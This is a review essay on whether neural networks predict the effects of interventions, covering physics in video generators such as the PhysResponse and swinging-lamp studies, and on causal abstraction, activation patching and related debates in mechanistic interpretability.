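Qwen3-VL is instructed to keep each change it proposes "realistic and physically plausible", which deliberately excludes unrealistic interventions. An image generator can draw a shark in a field without predicting the shark's effects, for example by leaving the grass upright under its weight.

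### Do video models learn the laws of motion?

Video makes such effects easier to measure, because physics determines how fast a ball should fall. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) cites work by Kang and colleagues and by Huberman and colleagues, who found that even larger video generators failed to extrapolate basic mechanics beyond their training range and instead imitated the nearest training example. For instance, a model trained on videos of balls moving at up to 4 metres per second might generate a ball moving at about 4 when asked for 6.

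*The Invisible Hand of Physics* decodes physical quantities, and whether a scene is physically plausible, from the internal layers of video generators whose output violates the corresponding physical laws. These models may therefore contain more information about physics than their videos show, but this doesn't mean they use it when they generate a video.

*Phantom* (2026) attributes the failures to the training objective. It argues that predicting the next frame rewards a model for plausible pictures but does not force it to learn physical laws, so models should also be trained to predict hidden physical quantities. *Learning How the World Evolves* (2026) also argues that realistic video is not enough, and presents a purpose-built model that it claims is the first video world model to extrapolate learned motion beyond its training distribution.

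The best evidence against existing general-purpose generators comes from Li, Zhang and colleagues' *PhysResponse* (2026). They gave ten models the first frame of a simulated scene and a prompt that specified the gravity, friction or initial speed. The scenes are everyday, such as a book sliding into a can, but gravity ranges from the Moon's (1.62 m/s²) to 24 m/s², about two and a half times the Earth's. A kitchen with the Moon's gravity counts as an unrealistic intervention here because nobody has filmed one.

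To estimate gravity in a generated video, researchers simulate the scene with many gravity values and choose the one that best matches the motion. This works only if the other settings are known. A sliding book that slows by 2 m/s every second could have a friction coefficient of 0.2 under a gravity of 10 m/s², or 0.4 under a gravity of 5 m/s². With friction fixed, the method recovers gravity from physically correct simulated videos with an error of 3.6%.

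The generators' errors were more than ten times as large. Within each scene, the gravity in the prompt barely correlated with the gravity in the video (between −0.13 and +0.16 for the ten models, compared with +0.77 for correct videos). When prompted for Moon gravity, MiniMax-H3, the most accurate model on gravity, produced a video that matched a gravity of 11.8 m/s², stronger than Earth's.

Li, Zhang and colleagues also used pairs of prompts on either side of a threshold. In one pair, a fast book should knock the can onto a shelf, while a slow one should leave it on the table. Guessing each outcome at random would get both right in 25% of pairs. Wan2.2-I2V-A14B got the most pairs right, with 31% for one style of prompt and 42% for a more detailed one. MiniMax-H3 was right on about two-thirds of individual videos near a threshold, but on only 19–23% of pairs. This can happen if a model tends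 to show the same outcome whatever the speed. Some of the prompts stated the expected outcome, so a model could have succeeded by depicting it without having to predict it.

Some caution about these figures is reasonable, because a computer scored the outcomes, and its scores matched human judgements on only 79% of the events that could be compared. Common measures of visual quality would have been worse, because repeating the first frame throughout the video beat every model on them, much as predicting no movement beat people on the towers in *CoPhy*.

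### A lamp in an earthquake

The strongest evidence for video models comes from a much narrower task. In *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained six image-to-video models on simulated videos of a lamp hanging from a ceiling during an earthquake. The models receive the ceiling's movement and must produce the lamp's movement. The training objective rewarded only accurate video and contained no physical equations.

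Before this training, none of the models produced a normal swing in any of the 60 test cases. Afterwards, the best of them, Wan2.2-I2V-A14B, predicted the lamp's horizontal position in unseen cases with an average error of 18.7 millimetres, less than one pixel.

The most relevant test keeps the first six seconds of an earthquake the same, then halfway through halves the shaking, stops it or switches it to a different pattern, unlike any training record. Wan followed 60 of 63 such changes accurately. Four of the other models followed between 53 and 63, and the weakest followed 27. A model that replayed a training video would fail this test, because each altered video shares its first six seconds with the original.

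They also tested whether the models followed a subtler law, that a pendulum takes slightly longer to complete a wide swing than a narrow one. A lamp that takes 2 seconds at 10 degrees takes about 2.14 seconds at 60 degrees. This effect accounts for only 0.74% of the squared movement in the training videos, so a model could ignore it with little loss of accuracy. Yet five of the six models reproduced it when the researchers released the lamp from different angles without an earthquake.

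For that result, the models were first given two seconds of the swing. When given only a single picture of a lamp at 60 degrees, Wan usually made it swing correctly, but another model, Hunyuan, left it hanging motionless in the air. With the two seconds of movement, Hunyuan made the lamp swing with nearly the right timing. A model that can reproduce the effect of gravity can therefore still generate a wrong video because it misinterprets the starting state, so the failures in *PhysResponse* also need careful interpretation.

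This result is hard to reconcile with the argument in *Phantom* that ordinary video training cannot teach physical laws, but it is still far from general competence. The models saw 5,206 videos of almost the same scene, from the same side and against a black background. Li, Wang and colleagues also tried a double pendulum and a rocking block, and found that models learned continuous motion better than brief impacts. Many everyday interventions, such as pushing a can with a book, depend on impacts.

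Wan2.2-I2V-A14B did best on both the outcome pairs in *PhysResponse* and the lamp, so the same network can ignore physical instructions in one setting and follow them in another. This is probably partly because the instructions come in different forms. In *PhysResponse*, the model receives a number in a sentence, and the captions of internet videos rarely mention the strength of gravity. For the lamp, it receives a video of the moving ceiling and precise measurements of the movement.

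Li, Zhang and colleagues found further support for this explanation. Training on 72,000 simulated videos with known settings reduced the errors, even for types of interaction left out of the training. Adding a component that reads the numbers directly reduced the errors further. But this training also makes the interventions less new. A model that has seen five strengths of gravity in thousands of videos no longer faces an unseen intervention when it applies one of them to a different scene.

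### Calculating the answer instead

A language model that can write and run programs could instead calculate how the lamp would swing on the Moon. It could write down the equation of a pendulum, replace 9.81 with 1.62 and find that each swing takes about two and a half times as long. It would not need a video of a lamp on the Moon, because the equation holds for any strength of gravity. It could also run the program thousands of times with different starting angles to produce an interventional distribution, which a verbal answer does not provide.

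When a model writes and runs a program to make a prediction, the result depends on both the model and the program, so a fair test would report results with and without tools. This may not matter to someone who only needs the prediction, but it matters a great deal to someone who wants to know what the network itself has learned, because a correct program can come from a textbook equation that the network could not apply without help.

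The approach also requires a known equation, and in many cells nobody knows how two genes interact. A language model can still write a simulation of the double knockout from the earlier sections, and the program will run, but the result (3, 4.2 or 6) will depend on which interaction the model wrote into the code.

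## What does this mean for causal explanations of neural networks?

The previous two sections covered tests of how well networks predict the effects of interventions on cells, lamps and other systems. Researchers can also intervene on a network itself by changing its activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. Mechanistic interpretability, the field of explaining networks through their internal workings, relies heavily on such interventions.

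### Explanations as predictions

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) take their account of explanation from the philosopher James Woodward. For Woodward, explaining an event means identifying what made a difference to it. A good explanation therefore lets us work out what would have happened if things had been different and, at least in principle, how to control the outcome. For example, if a lamp went out because somebody cut its cable, it would have stayed on if the cable had been left intact.

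A causal explanation of a network is a prediction about interventions on that network. It has to generalise, because nobody can try every intervention. If a layer has 1,000 activations and we can either leave each one alone or set it to zero, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible edits.

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) points out that in one sense we already know all the causal facts about a network, since its weights and functions determine the result of every edit. But a list of a billion weights doesn't help anyone understand the network. Researchers therefore look for a much shorter description that predicts the same results, though it can be wrong about edits nobody has tried.

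Suppose a network has two activations, h₁ and h₂, and computes y = h₁ + h₂. The two are equal on all natural inputs, perhaps because training produced two copies of the same unit. Someone who only observes the network might explain it as y = 2h₁, which fits all of these inputs. For example, when both activations are 3, the network returns 6, as the explanation predicts.

Now we set h₁ to 0 and leave h₂ at 3. The explanation predicts 0, but the network returns 3. The rival explanation y = 2h₂ is also wrong, since it predicts 6. In fact, the formula

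y = a·h₁ + (2 − a)·h₂

fits every natural input whatever the value of a, and only an edit that makes h₁ and h₂ differ can show that a = 1. No natural input produces the pair (0, 3), so this is an unrealistic intervention. A more realistic edit, which kept the two activations equal, would have told us nothing about a.

### Matching an algorithm to a network

A simple causal model is a causal abstraction of a more detailed system if it correctly predicts the effects of matched interventions on that system. In interpretability, the simple model is usually an algorithm that a person can understand, and the detailed system is the network.

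Geiger, Harding and Icard illustrate the idea with a task from psychology. Someone sees two pairs of objects and has to say whether the relation within each pair is the same. The answer is yes if both pairs match or if neither does. A natural algorithm has three steps:

1. B₁ := 1 if the first pair matches, and 0 otherwise.
2. B₂ := 1 if the second pair matches, and 0 otherwise.
3. Answer yes if B₁ = B₂.

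A small network, adapted from one of theirs, receives four inputs that are each 0 or 1. It computes four activations:

p = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

q = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

r = max(0, x₃ − x₄)

s = max(0, x₄ − x₃)

The network answers yes if p + q equals r + s. If the first pair matches, p and q are both 0, and otherwise one of them is 1. We might therefore guess that p and q together play the role of B₁, while r and s play the role of B₂.

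An interchange intervention tests this guess by giving part of the network the activations it would have had for a different input. Suppose the main input is (1, 1, 1, 0), so only the first pair matches and the answer is no.

1. Run the network on a second input, such as (1, 0, 0, 0), and record p = 1 and q = 0.
2. Run it again on the main input, but replace p and q with the recorded values. Now p + q = 1 and r + s = 1, so the network answers yes.
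3. Do the same to the algorithm. The first pair of the second input does not match, so we set B₁ to 0. The second pair of the main input does not match either, so B₂ = 0 and the algorithm answers yes.

The two answers agree. Suppose we had instead guessed that p and r play the role of B₁. Copying those two activations would leave p + q = 1 and r + s = 0, so the network would answer no while the algorithm still answered yes. Both guesses fit the network's ordinary behaviour, but the intervention shows that the second is wrong.

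The general condition is that we get the same result whether we edit the network and translate its state into the algorithm's variables, or translate the edit and run the algorithm. If τ translates states and ω translates edits, then for every edit i in some chosen set,

τ(network after i) = algorithm after ω(i).

With four binary inputs, there are only 16 × 16 = 256 combinations of a main and a second input, so we can test them all. In a language model, we can only test a sample. Researchers report the interchange intervention accuracy, which is the share of cases in which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts.

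Trained networks rarely store each variable in its own neurons. In earlier work, Geiger and several co-authors trained a network on the matching task and found no set of individual neurons that corresponded to B₁, but they did find the algorithm after rotating the space of activations. As a simpler example, suppose one neuron stores a + b and another stores a − b. If a = 2 and b = 1, the neurons hold 3 and 1. To change a to 5 without affecting b, we have to set both neurons, to 6 and 4. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns such a change of coordinates from examples of the answers that the algorithm predicts, without changing the network's weights.

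### Faithful on which inputs?

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) want an explanation to match a network's internal steps as well as its outputs. They call an explanation explanatorily faithful over a data distribution D to the extent that the activations it gives at each layer match the network's own on inputs from D.

This definition is stricter than comparing answers, because it also counts differences in how the answers are produced. A pocket calculator and a schoolchild, for example, can agree on every sum but work it out differently. Under this definition, faithfulness is also relative to a dataset D, which the researcher chooses. An explanation that is faithful on English news articles might fail on computer code.

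It also leaves open what happens after an edit. Suppose both activations in our first example simply copy an input x. Consider this explanation:

h₁ := x

h₂ := x

y := 2h₁

The explanation gives the correct activations and output for every input, so it is perfectly faithful over any D. It still gives the wrong answer when we set h₁ to 0. Ayonrinde and Jaburi separately require explanations in mechanistic interpretability to be causal and falsifiable, so they would probably reject this one. The causal requirement is the one that rules it out, but to apply it, someone has to specify which edits the explanation should cover.

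### Estimands, interventions and equivalence classes

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues argue in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) that interpretability researchers should state three things they often leave implicit. The estimand is the exact quantity that would answer their question. The intervention class is the set of changes needed to estimate it. The equivalence class is the set of hypotheses that researchers cannot tell apart using the available evidence.

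In the example of h₁ and h₂, the estimand might be the change in y when we set h₁ to 0. The intervention class is then edits to h₁ alone. If we have only observed the network, the equivalence class contains the formula for every value of a. After one edit to h₁, it contains only the formula with a = 1, provided we are right to consider only formulas of this form. Joshi and colleagues compare this to having two iron filings, one of them magnetised, which we can tell apart with a magnet but not by looking at them or weighing them.

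Their main example is a language model that refuses harmful requests. They separate the three levels of Pearl's hierarchy:

| Level | Question | What the evidence supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Associational | Do certain activations go with refusal? | Refusal can be read off this layer | This layer computes refusal |
| Interventional | Does replacing these activations change how often the model refuses? | Editing here changes refusal under the tested conditions | This is *the* refusal mechanism, or the edit will work on new jailbreaks |
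| Counterfactual | On this prompt, where a jailbreak succeeded, which edit would have caused a refusal? | This edit would have worked in this case | The same edit will work on other prompts |

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals. The right-hand column matters most to people who want to use an explanation for safety, because future attackers will write jailbreaks that no researcher has tested.

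Joshi and colleagues then apply their framework to three common kinds of result. In one, researchers use activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a network into another. For instance, they might copy part of the run for "The managers" into the run for "The manager" and find that the model continues with "are" instead of "is". People often describe the patched components as the mechanism for the behaviour. The experiment shows that changing these components is enough to change the output, but it does not show that the model needs them, and changing other components might have worked just as well. Joshi and colleagues recommend testing whether restoring the components restores the behaviour and whether corrupting them destroys it.

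Sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as combinations of a few "features" from a large dictionary, are another case. Many dictionaries can reconstruct the same activations about equally well, for much the same reason that many sets of latent variables can account for the same photographs. Accurate reconstruction therefore doesn't show that an autoencoder has found the model's concepts, though researchers may report it as evidence. They may also point to convincing descriptions of the features, but Joshi and colleagues cite work in which automatic scores for such descriptions were high even on networks with random weights. Joshi and colleagues would want evidence that the training data vary enough to single out one dictionary. If sentiment and topic always change together in the data, no method can learn them as separate features from those data alone.

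Researchers sometimes find that adding a vector to a model's activations makes the model more polite or makes it refuse more often. The first result gives them a way to control politeness, but doesn't establish that the model has a politeness variable. The vector could also affect other concepts, and a different vector might work equally well. It would be more plausible that the model has such a variable if the effect persisted on new kinds of text, left unrelated behaviour unchanged and combined predictably with other edits.

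### Do papers claim more than they show?

To find out how common such gaps are, Joshi and colleagues ran a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers. They rated the method behind each claim and the language used to state it separately on Pearl's hierarchy. They classed probing, which trains a classifier to predict a concept from a network's activations, as associational. They classed wording such as "encodes", "computes" and "the circuit" as counterfactual.

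Of the 185 scorable claims, 53.5% used language from a higher level than the method. The gap was one level for 41.1% of claims and two levels for 12.4%. On average, the share of claims with a gap was 64% in papers on discovering circuits and 35% in applied papers.

These figures are much less certain than they look. Language models did the annotation, with some human oversight. When seven models classified the same claims from the same instructions, they found gaps in between 34% and 66% of them. Their agreement on the level of the language was 0.56, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, which is below the threshold of 0.6 that Joshi and colleagues had set. Even Claude Opus 4.5, the model behind the headline figure, found gaps in only 41.9% of claims when it worked from a fixed prompt without the tools and human oversight of the original session.

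The rules for classifying language are also debatable. A paper that says a circuit "may encode" something received the same level as one that says it does. "The circuit" may mean the one just described, without implying that it is the only one. Joshi and colleagues found that dropping the cases that rest only on such conventional phrases lowers the share to 47.0%.

A more basic problem is that the paper classifies "encodes" inconsistently. Its instructions for annotators put the word at the counterfactual level, but its checklist for researchers puts "X encodes Y" at the associational level. A researcher who trained a probe and wrote that the model "encodes" sentiment would therefore pass the checklist but have a two-level gap in the pilot. The instructions also treat interchange interventions as interventional evidence, while the checklist treats them as counterfactual. If one paper classifies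 the same terms in two ways, it is hard to blame other researchers for using them loosely.

The pilot is reasonable evidence that the field's vocabulary is ambiguous, but Joshi and colleagues rightly say that nobody should cite it as evidence that interpretability findings are unreliable. The worked cases support the framework better than the percentage does.

### Running the same prompt again

Joshi and colleagues also claim that counterfactual statements about language models are "largely unverifiable without controlled supervision". This is much less convincing for a neural network than it would be for patients, whom nobody can treat twice from the same starting point.

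They consider a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and ask what it would have output if its layer 5 activations had been those for "The Colosseum is in". The standard steps for answering a counterfactual question like this are abduction, action and prediction. They argue that activation patching performs only the action, because the other two steps need a structural causal model.

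A neural network is a structural causal model whose equations we know. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe neural networks as deterministic functions on which experiments are perfectly reproducible. Once we know the prompt and the weights, there is no hidden noise left to infer, so abduction is trivial. We then replace the activations at layer 5 and run the rest of the network. If the model samples its words at random, we can save the random numbers and reuse them. The result is what this model would have output on this prompt with this edit.

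Joshi and colleagues' formula for necessity compares a model's output on one prompt with its output on the same prompt after an ablation, which removes a component by overwriting its activations. This also requires running the model twice. Counterfactuals are usually harder to answer than interventional questions, but here that order is almost reversed. A unit-level counterfactual takes one extra run, while an interventional distribution requires running the edited model on many prompts and deciding which prompts to include.

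The claim is more plausible for counterfactuals about concepts. Suppose we ask whether a model would have refused if it had recognised a request as dangerous. We first have to decide which activations count as recognising danger. Several edits to the activations may seem suitable and give different results, just as there were several ways to turn a pair of dice so that they add up to 7.

"Without this component" can mean several things. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) lists setting an activation to zero, to its average, or to its value on another input, among other options. If h₁ and h₂ are both 3 and h₁ averages 3 over all inputs, replacing h₁ with its average changes nothing, while replacing it with zero halves the output. Both results are easy to verify, but it is harder to decide which one answers the question and to know whether the answer will be the same on the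 next prompt.

### Activations that never occur naturally

Editing a network's activations can give misleading answers if it puts the network into a state that it would never reach by itself. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that this happens easily. Suppose the natural values of two activations fill a disc of radius 1 centred on zero. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are on its edge. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, about 1.41 from the centre. The paper proves that swapping coordinates often enough will take us out of the natural region unless that region is a box aligned with the axes.

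Grant and colleagues also examined three popular methods on real networks: patching along an average difference, sparse autoencoders and a version of DAS. In each case, the edited activations were further from the natural ones than two natural samples were from each other. Other researchers have multiplied feature values by up to 15. Grant and colleagues stress that a method's conclusions are not wrong just because its edited activations leave the natural distribution.

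An edit that creates unnatural activations can be harmless, depending on the claim it is meant to support. If a later layer only uses the sum h₁ + h₂, changing (h₁, h₂) from (3, 3) to (4, 2) creates an unnatural pair but has no effect on the output. The same edit would mislead somebody who wanted to know how much h₁ contributes by itself.

Other departures switch on parts of the network that are normally inactive. Suppose the network in our example actually computes

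y = h₁ + h₂ − 3·max(0, h₂ − h₁ − 2).

On natural inputs h₁ and h₂ are equal, so the last term is zero and the network behaves exactly as before. If both are 3 and we set h₁ to 0, the last term becomes −3 and the output is 0. The explanation y = 2h₁ also predicts 0, so the experiment appears to confirm it. But if we make a smaller edit and set h₁ to 2, the last term stays at zero and the output is 5, while the explanation predicts 4.

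An unnatural edit may also have effects the researcher does not measure. It might produce the expected answer on the test prompts but also change the model's behaviour in some other context.

Patching a direction in activation space can create a related illusion, which Grant and colleagues credit to Makelov and colleagues (2023). Suppose the activation u is 1 for singular subjects and −1 for plural ones, but no later layer uses it. Another activation, d, would affect the output if it changed, but it is always 0. Neither helps the network choose between "is" and "are".

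Now we patch the direction that points equally along u and d. The singular sentence has (u, d) = (1, 0) and the plural one has (−1, 0). Giving the singular sentence the plural sentence's value along this direction changes (1, 0) to (0, −1). The patch uses the information in u to change d, which the network never does. Because the change in d changes the output, we could wrongly conclude that we have found where the network stores grammatical number.

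Grant and colleagues propose adding a penalty to the search for an alignment to keep edited activations closer to natural ones. When they tested it with DAS on a language model with 7 billion parameters, the penalty did this without lowering accuracy. A modified version also improved results for unfamiliar interventions on artificial tasks. The researchers present this as a first step.

The penalty alone is not enough, because the edit that distinguished y = h₁ + h₂ from y = 2h₁ was itself unnatural. If we allowed only natural activations, we could not tell the two explanations apart. This does not matter to someone who only wants to predict the network's ordinary outputs, but someone who plans to delete h₁ to make the network smaller needs to know what happens at (0, 3), however unnatural it is. A sensible compromise is to try edits of several sizes and report how far each one moves the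 activations from the natural data. If small and large edits support different explanations, as they do above, neither explanation should be applied to both.

### Maps that are too flexible

DAS looks for an algorithm's variables using only linear changes of coordinates. The definition of causal abstraction does not require this, and Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if any map is allowed, researchers can match any network to any algorithm under reasonable assumptions. As Geiger, Harding and Icard summarise them, the network must give the right answers, be large enough to hold the algorithm, and lose roughly no information from one layer to the next.

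A circuit that Geiger, Harding and Icard discuss helps explain this. It solves the matching task and has two internal variables. D₁ records whether the first pair matches, and D₂ computes the final answer directly from all four inputs. The circuit outputs D₂ and never uses D₁.

No part of the circuit checks the second pair separately, but we can define B₂ as 1 whenever D₁ equals D₂. To set B₁ to 1, we fix D₁ at 1 and rewire D₂ so that it checks only the second pair. With edits like these, the circuit passes every test for the three-step algorithm. But the edits themselves perform much of the computation, and changing D₁ alone has no effect on the output.

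Researchers who use only linear maps may miss variables that a network stores in some other way, but with unrestricted maps they will find whatever they are looking for. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to choose maps between these extremes without an assumption about how networks store information. Small networks sometimes use nonlinear codes. In 2025, Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no nonlinear causal variable in a pretrained large language model, but researchers who search only with linear maps would not find one.

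Geiger, Harding and Icard respond that the result is less damaging than it looks, because we can learn from even a complicated map how to control a network in terms we understand, which is what an explanation must provide on Woodward's account. They are therefore inclined to say that, if we care only about one fixed task, the circuit does implement the algorithm. They accept that this seems wrong to many people and attribute this intuition to generalisation.

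Suppose a child solves the matching task with shapes and faces, and we explain this by the three-step algorithm. We would then expect her to solve it with arrows too, as soon as she can tell up from down. The explanation is useful because it lets us predict this. If we build a map to fit one set of inputs, we can't use it to predict how the network will treat an arrow.

This suggests testing a map on inputs and edits that were not used to find it. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite 2025 work by Huang and colleagues, who used linear maps to locate variables in language models. They then used those variables to predict whether the models would answer unfamiliar versions of a task correctly. One task is to decide whether a price lies between two numbers, and the new versions change the currency to Canadian dollars or Turkish lira. The variables helped to predict the model's behaviour in cases where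 other methods struggled. Successful prediction on new versions of a task is better evidence for an explanation than a high score on the original inputs, and the test applies equally to linear and nonlinear maps.

### Causes that back each other up

Edits can also miss real causes. Mueller argues that interpretability has inherited this problem from the philosopher David Lewis's counterfactual theory of causation. In its simplest form, the theory counts one event as a cause of another if the second would not have happened without the first. This fails when either of two causes would have been enough on its own.

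Suppose a network computes y = max(h₁, h₂) and both activations are 3. Setting either one to 0 leaves the output at 3, so someone who tests one component at a time will conclude that neither matters. But setting both to 0 reduces the output to 0. The same thing happens in a cell when two genes do the same job.

Testing pairs solves this example but soon takes a lot of compute. A network with 1,000 components has 499,500 pairs and more than 166 million groups of three. Researchers can narrow the search by guessing which components are similar, but they will miss any backup they fail to guess.

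Mueller also warns against linking causes into chains. In an example from the philosophical literature, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, the hiker ducks, and the hiker survives. She ducked because of the boulder and survived because she ducked. But she did not survive because of the boulder, since she would have survived without it.

In the same way, an early component of a network may affect a later one that affects the output, yet have no overall effect on the output itself. Methods that keep only components with an overall effect on the output will then leave out part of the explanation. Mueller found an example in Pythia 70M, a small language model that can continue numbered lists. An earlier study had identified a feature that promotes the next number in a sequence, but the study's diagram showed nothing leading to that feature.

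Mueller repeated the analysis with the activation of this feature as the outcome, instead of the model's answer. He found features that detect particular numbers. These feed into features for lists of numbers, which feed into features for increasing sequences. Knowing this makes it easier to predict what the model will do with an unfamiliar list. But he also found features for citations in square brackets, which may matter only because the sample contained many citations. Mueller recommends using more varied data and testing explanations on data that differ from the original sample in controlled ways.

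### Is success on useful tasks enough?

Some interpretability researchers would avoid most of these difficulties by setting a different goal. Joshi and colleagues discuss a 2025 proposal by Nanda and colleagues to choose practical tasks on which success would bring the field closer to some ultimate aim, and to judge methods by their performance on those tasks. A probe that catches harmful requests, or a vector that makes a model refuse them, is useful whether or not anyone has found the model's true variables.

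This view has had some successes. Interpretability has helped chess grandmasters improve, and steering vectors produce refusals. The view is also a good corrective to scores such as reconstruction accuracy, which can be high even when a method has discovered very little.

Joshi and colleagues answer that success on a task is informative only if it depends on something that persists when the task changes. They give several examples of success that did not carry over, including edits to a model's knowledge that disappeared when someone rephrased the question, and probes based on sparse autoencoders that failed on data unlike their training data. In their view, researchers can use a theory of identifiability to learn in advance which assumption to check and what will go wrong if it is false.

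A pragmatist can reply that rephrased questions and unfamiliar data should have been among the tasks. This is fair, and it brings the two sides closer together. The formula y = 2h₁ is perfect for predicting y on natural inputs, but if the task includes deleting h₁, a practical test will expose the mistake without any causal theory. Joshi and colleagues also accept that different uses need different amounts of detail. Steering a model may require only the group of activations connected with a concept, while changing a single fact requires finding that fact separately.

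They also concede that nobody has yet shown that their framework predicts failures before they happen, so the pragmatist can reasonably ask for that evidence. The pragmatic approach is weakest when nobody can list the relevant tasks beforehand. A company that tests a refusal vector on a thousand known jailbreaks learns how well the vector works on those and similar ones, but whether it will stop a new kind of jailbreak depends on why it worked on the old ones.
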